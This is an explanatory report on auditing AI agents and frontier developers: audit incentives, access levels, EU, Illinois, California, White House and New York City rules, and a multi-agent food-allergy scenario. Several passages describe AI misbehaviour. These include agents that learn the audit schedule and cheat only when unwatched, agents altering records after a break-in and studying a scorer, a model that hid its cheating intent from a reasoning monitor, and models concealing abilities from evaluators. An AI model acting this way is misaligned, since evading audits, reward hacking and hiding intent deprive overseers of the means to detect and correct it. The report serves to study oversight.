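An agent that can learn the audit schedule is also hard to deter. Suppose it can give up 3 points to find out whether the provider will audit its run, and then breaks the rule only when no audit is coming. If the provider audits 5% of runs, the agent gains 20 points in the other 95%, for an average of 16 points per run after subtracting the 3. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the agent never risks it. The provider would need to audit more than 85% of runs to make this strategy a net loss.

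Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face attack. The main evidence of the break-in survived the agents' attempts to alter records. In their view, the failures were in the penalty and the timing. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which meant losing only the credit for an exercise that many couldn't solve anyway, and stopping earned nothing. The agents also had reason to study the scorer because OpenAI had fixed its method in advance. Giving agents some credit for recognising an impossible task and stopping would have made the attack less attractive without extra auditing.

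The working paper is theoretical and hasn't been peer reviewed. Its agents respond exactly to the incentives in the model, but a trained language model may not. Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty doesn't necessarily change how an agent ranks its actions. Their warning about concealment has some experimental support, though. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with penalties for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about its intention, so the monitor reading its reasoning caught less of the cheating.

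A provider can test whether its detection rate has become misleading by planting known violations, hidden in the ways it expects agents to use, and measuring how many its auditors find. A fall in real detections would be reassuring if auditors still found most of the planted cases, although these can't represent concealment methods the provider hasn't thought of.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

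The grades discussed so far leave open how much of a company an auditor gets to see. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the companies building the most advanced AI, published a scale for this when it launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's head is Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, and the framework has 47 co-authors. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

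| Level | Access and scope | Reliance on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited review of particular systems, using the model and some internal information | High |
| 2 | A broader review of the company, with internal documents, staff interviews and models in internal use | Moderate |
| 3 | Deeper, longer-term access that lets auditors check claims against original records and systems | Low |
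| 4 | Continuous verification that can withstand active deception, strong enough to support a treaty | Very low |

The framework recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. According to the framework, the higher levels need further technical work before auditors can apply them.

A high level of access doesn't by itself make the evidence trustworthy. Auditors could read a company's source code and every log, but their evidence would still score only 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale if the company could have edited the logs. The access and evidence scales are therefore best used together.

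Testing a model only from outside can miss abilities that it deliberately hides. The UK's AI Security Institute tried ten ways of detecting such models, and had very little success with those that relied on the models' outputs. Reading transcripts, by software or by hand, failed because the models gave no obvious hints. Hall and Thompson used different transcripts and newer auditors, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 80% they report. An auditor who can't examine the inside of a model has reason to be careful about certifying that the model lacks an ability.

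Cost is one objection to deeper audits. The Hugging Face inquiry used $400,000 of computing, a small sum for OpenAI but a large one for most nonprofits. Auditors with enough money can still lack computing capacity. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its models could process for them, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A developer that controls an auditor's computing power can therefore slow an audit without refusing any request.

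Developers also object that outsiders might leak model weights, source code or security weaknesses. Auditors, in turn, need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. Technical methods can resolve part of this conflict. MINT Research describes tests in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure calculation took just over a minute. These methods work well for running a fixed set of questions on a model, but they would be much harder to use for an interview or an open-ended search through a company's emails.

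The shortage of auditors may take longest to fix. Auditors must understand frontier models, security and investigation, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. AVERI's framework calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. Going by Scholl's argument, though, a crowded market could lower quality if companies choose their own auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that auditors who would get a 3 for control barely exist. Filling that gap would take a public body or an insurer willing to pay, and a legal right to enter the company.

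As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published an audit that states which AI Assurance Level it met. In November, OpenAI promised its assessors access that could take them beyond level 1, but it has the right to withhold information from Apollo, which rules out level 4 for Apollo's assessment.

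## Audit and monitoring duties in law and voluntary agreements

As of December 2026, few AI companies have a legal duty to let outsiders check their agents. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers starting in 2028, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to the end of 2027. Six companies have an agreement with the White House that they can leave without penalty. New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, but researchers found that few employers had published one.

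| | Whom it binds | What someone examines | What it requires | Who sees the results | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, high-risk rules | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI | One AI system | Checks before use, logs, human oversight, monitoring | Mainly the authorities | Correction or withdrawal, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| **Illinois SB 315** | The largest AI developers | The developer's safety practices | Annual outside audit, incident reports | The state and the public, with redactions | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
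| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | AI auditors | The auditor | Registration, with optional state recognition | The public, in part | Removal from the list |
| **White House accord** | Six companies, voluntarily | Each company's controls on its models | Internal monitoring, outside audit | The company's board | No legal penalty |
| **Singapore's framework** | Nobody | Agents, alone and together | Nothing, but recommends testing and monitoring | The company decides | No penalty |
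| **NIST's initiative** | Nobody | Agents' identity and security | Nothing | – | No penalty |
| **New York City Local Law 144** | Employers | One hiring tool | Annual outside audit for bias | The public, in summary | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

None of these laws or voluntary agreements requires formal verification. Only Singapore's framework and a few clauses of the EU Act call for examining how AI systems affect one another.

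### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its most detailed duties for a list of "high-risk" uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The lender's three agents would count as a high-risk system, but the invoice company's agents would not, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. Petrol pricing and share trading aren't on it either, so the high-risk rules don't cover some of the markets where different companies' agents affect one another most.

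If the lender built its own system, it would have to document the design and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before using it. Companies do this assessment themselves for credit scoring, though some biometric systems need an outside body. A check like this would score at most 1 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor its operation. It doesn't specify which fields most systems must log, so the lender might comply with a log that leaves out the date of each income check. It doesn't require tamper-evident logs either. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

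A person must also be able to overrule the system or stop it. The lender would have to monitor the system's performance after launch and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Where relevant, this monitoring has to analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include an AI assistant that an applicant uses to fill in the form. But the Act gives the lender no right to see the assistant's logs.

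These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses now deferred to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarifies a grace period. A system on the market before the deadline is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. A lender that launched its agents in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules, though perhaps not for long, because developers change AI agents often.

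Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, but neither concerns groups of agents.

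### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the most duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2027 these developers must file a statement with the state that identifies the company and its main owners. From 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't require independent audits.

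The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. That is a stronger right than Apollo has under its agreement with OpenAI, though the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and could choose another the following year, which gives the auditor the same reason to please its client that the pollution auditors in Gujarat had.

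The audit mainly tests whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. A vague framework would make the audit easier to pass, although the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can also request access, but the law allows the developer to redact their copy too.

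A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Computing alone cost $400,000 in the Hugging Face inquiry, so a thorough audit of a large developer might cost more than the penalty for not having one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas an EU fine of 3% would be $600 million. Bad publicity may well deter developers more than the penalty does.

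Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Most types of incident the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage. The other type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It isn't clear that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify.

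Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. California is trying to create one, and its governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become a recognised "independent verification organization". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any AI company to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

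From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits unregistered auditors from selling or conducting certain AI audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the final version, under which auditors can't seek a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The draft was better on this point, because an auditor who hopes to work for a client soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient during it.

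### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't set standards for auditors' independence or require companies to publish the findings. A company could therefore comply with the accord even if it hired a lenient auditor and kept a critical report private.

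After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies that signed the AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

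Congress may eventually make some of these duties compulsory. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. Competitors that agree on standards privately face legal risks, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development.

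Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to match it. The most detailed public result so far is a set of restricted agreements that OpenAI reached in November with its four assessors.

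US supervisors have stationed examiners inside the largest banks for decades. A review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that examiners had often been too deferential to the banks. AI evaluators stationed inside developers could become too deferential as well, and they lack bank examiners' legal powers. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but it would make developers more worried about leaks.

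### A deal between two companies' agents

Suppose a school caterer in Ireland has an agent that buys food, and a wholesaler has one that sells it. The caterer's agent may accept a substitute only if the wholesaler marks it as equivalent. The wholesaler's agent marks a product as equivalent if it is the same type and size and costs about the same.

The caterer's usual nut-free oat bars are out of stock. The wholesaler's agent offers another brand, correctly lists hazelnuts among the ingredients, and marks the bar as equivalent. The caterer's agent accepts. A child with a nut allergy eats one at school and ends up in hospital.

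Both agents followed their rules, but the two companies meant different things by "equivalent". Existing law leaves the following duties:

| | Has to notice | Has to keep records | Has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer | Yes, under food law | Of who supplied the bars | Probably |
| Wholesaler | Yes, under food law | Of who supplied the bars and which business bought them | Possibly |
| Maker of either agent's software | No specific duty | No specific duty | Possibly, under product liability law |
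| Developer of the underlying AI model | Only certain serious risks and incidents | Only about those | Probably not |
| Anyone, for what the two agents did together | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

AI law helps very little here. Buying snacks isn't a high-risk use, so even after December 2027 the EU AI Act would not require either company to keep logs under Article 12 or have a person oversee the purchase. The model's developer has to report serious incidents, but it would first have to hear about this one, and its model followed the instructions it was given. Illinois law wouldn't help even if the child lived there, because it covers injuries after a loss of control, and nobody lost control of either agent.

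Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It recommends that companies limit what agents can do, make people accountable for them, and test agents together as well as individually. A joint test with an out-of-stock product might have exposed the two meanings of "equivalent". But the framework is voluntary, and the caterer couldn't run the test without the wholesaler's cooperation.

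The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) lists the initiative's subjects as identity, security and interoperability. An identity standard could help prove which company's agent marked the bar as equivalent. An interoperability standard could let the agents exchange messages reliably, but they could still use the same word in different ways. The initiative doesn't oblige anyone to adopt what it produces.

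Ordinary food law does more, because it requires EU businesses to be able to identify who supplied their food and which businesses they sold it to. Investigators could therefore trace the oat bars within hours. Caterers must also provide information about allergens, so the caterer would probably answer to the child's family. Either company must act if it has reason to believe that food is unsafe.

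A new EU directive on product liability might also help the family. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A lawyer could argue that the maker of a purchasing agent should expect selling agents to use "equivalent" loosely.

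But food law doesn't require anyone to keep the agents' messages, so investigators might trace every oat bar without learning why the caterer bought them.

The companies could fill this gap by contract. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests that a company require logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, and settle in advance who is liable if the agent exceeds its authority. The advice is for contracts between a company and its AI supplier, but the caterer and the wholesaler could add similar terms to their supply contract. Their liability term would need to be broader, because neither agent exceeded its authority.

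Purely financial harm can fall outside even the older laws. Suppose two wholesalers' agents learn, without any agreement, to keep the price of oat bars high. Schools would pay more, yet no one would have a duty to notice this, keep both companies' records or answer for the extra cost.

### Is the EU AI Act ready for agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice, for several reasons:

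- **Accuracy.** The Act assumes that someone can judge an output correct or incorrect. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer.
- **Attacks.** The Act's list of attacks that companies must guard against doesn't include hidden instructions on a web page that an agent reads.
- **Data.** Its rules on data assume that a company collects the data before launch, whereas agents keep collecting it.
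- **Stopping.** It treats stopping a system as straightforward, but an agent may already have done something irreversible.

They also ask who should deal with harm that arises between agents when no single model's output is harmful. The EU's code of practice for model developers acknowledges such risks but, they argue, gives no guidance on reducing them.

Defenders of the Act can reply that its existing duties are broad enough. It requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and requires technical documentation to describe such interactions. The Act leaves the details to technical standards so that lawmakers don't have to amend it whenever the technology changes. General laws on food, products and contracts still apply.

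This reply is fairly convincing in the lender's case. The lender runs all three agents, so it can test them as a group and keep one set of logs, and a good standard could specify how. Some of the problems that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe are also easier to solve for particular tasks. For example, there is a correct answer to whether an approval was valid at the moment of payment, and a caterer can make purchases reversible by holding each order for an hour before it becomes final.

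The reply is weaker for the caterer and the wholesaler because their agents aren't high-risk. The duties that defenders cite don't apply to them, and better standards for high-risk systems wouldn't change that. Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend AI Office guidance for model developers and standards that deal explicitly with agents. Both would be useful, but the guidance can't give a caterer the right to see a wholesaler's logs.

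### How New York City's audit mandate worked

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is one of the few AI audit requirements with a track record. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the previous year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

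For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each racial, ethnic and sex group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

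In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. If a manager makes the final choice, an employer may conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell this employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

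The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's telephone line with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Rejected applicants also rarely know that software was involved, so few would have known to complain.

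Audits under Local Law 144 could also miss a group-level outcome. If an employer uses one tool to read CVs, another to score video interviews and a third to rank the remaining applicants, it could publish a favourable audit of each tool even though the overall process is unfair, as with the lender's three agents.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Its thresholds for revenue and computing leave a developer much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The state will also publish a list of developers that have filed statements, so the public will know whose audits to expect. But the attorney general will still need staff who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one. New York City's officials had trouble with the much simpler task of finding out whether audits existed.

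### Proposals that combine checks before, during and after use

Tuan and Sanyal propose that an agent should need a certificate before it goes live and should be monitored afterwards. Their software generates test situations from an industry's regulations. For a rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, it would create transactions just above and below that amount. The agent then gets a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected, and the certificate applies only to the version tested.

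In one example from a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers ran alongside the normal process without making real decisions. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulated tests found the setting. Vietnamese law holds the bank, rather than the software company, responsible for missed matches, so the bank has good reason to pay for such tests.

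In a pilot with 1,800 test situations, the method covered 48.3% of the relevant regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for the common approach of inventing different types of customer. Its advantage over simply asking a language model to write tests was not statistically reliable. A certificate based on tests that miss about half the requirements would need to list the ones left out.

The company that uses the agent would bear the cost each time it installs a new version. Checking 500 test results at five minutes each would take staff about 42 hours per version. That would be a much greater burden for a school caterer than for a large bank, and the tests still wouldn't show how the caterer's agent behaves with the wholesaler's.

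Lupo and colleagues want to connect each legal duty to a claim about the system, then to a control and the evidence that the control works. Software would continually check the evidence and convert it into passes and fails. These would add up to a result for each system, each organisation and eventually a whole sector. Auditors would examine the chain of evidence. The user of the AI would pay to connect its tools at the start but might save on later audits.

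Adding up passes and fails has the same weakness as the lender's local checks, so someone also has to write claims about the group as a whole and collect evidence for them. For the caterer and the wholesaler, one such claim might be that both agents treat products with different allergens as different products. Each company would have to supply half of the evidence.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, goes furthest towards formal verification. It proposes a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects on them, and a verifier that provides an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification. Building a sufficiently accurate model would account for most of the cost. Aircraft designers already had the physics of flight, whereas the caterer would need a model of how other companies' agents use words. Public money could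 pay for some of the early research. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on similar ideas.

None of these three proposals gives an investigator both companies' records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, addresses this gap more directly by considering agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. If each message carried an identifier, the caterer could show who had offered the oat bar, and the logs could show what information each agent had at the time. Companies that run agents would pay for storage and monitoring. Their customers would give up some privacy, because the logs of an agent's purchases would show what its owner buys.

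Independent audit adds costs for auditors, developers and the state. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the state's scheme for auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Fees paid by auditors are meant to support the scheme, so auditors will probably pass some of the cost on to the companies they audit. In Illinois, large developers must together cover the state's costs. If those costs matched California's estimate and ten developers split them equally, each would pay $500,000 to $1 million a year, in addition to paying its own auditor.
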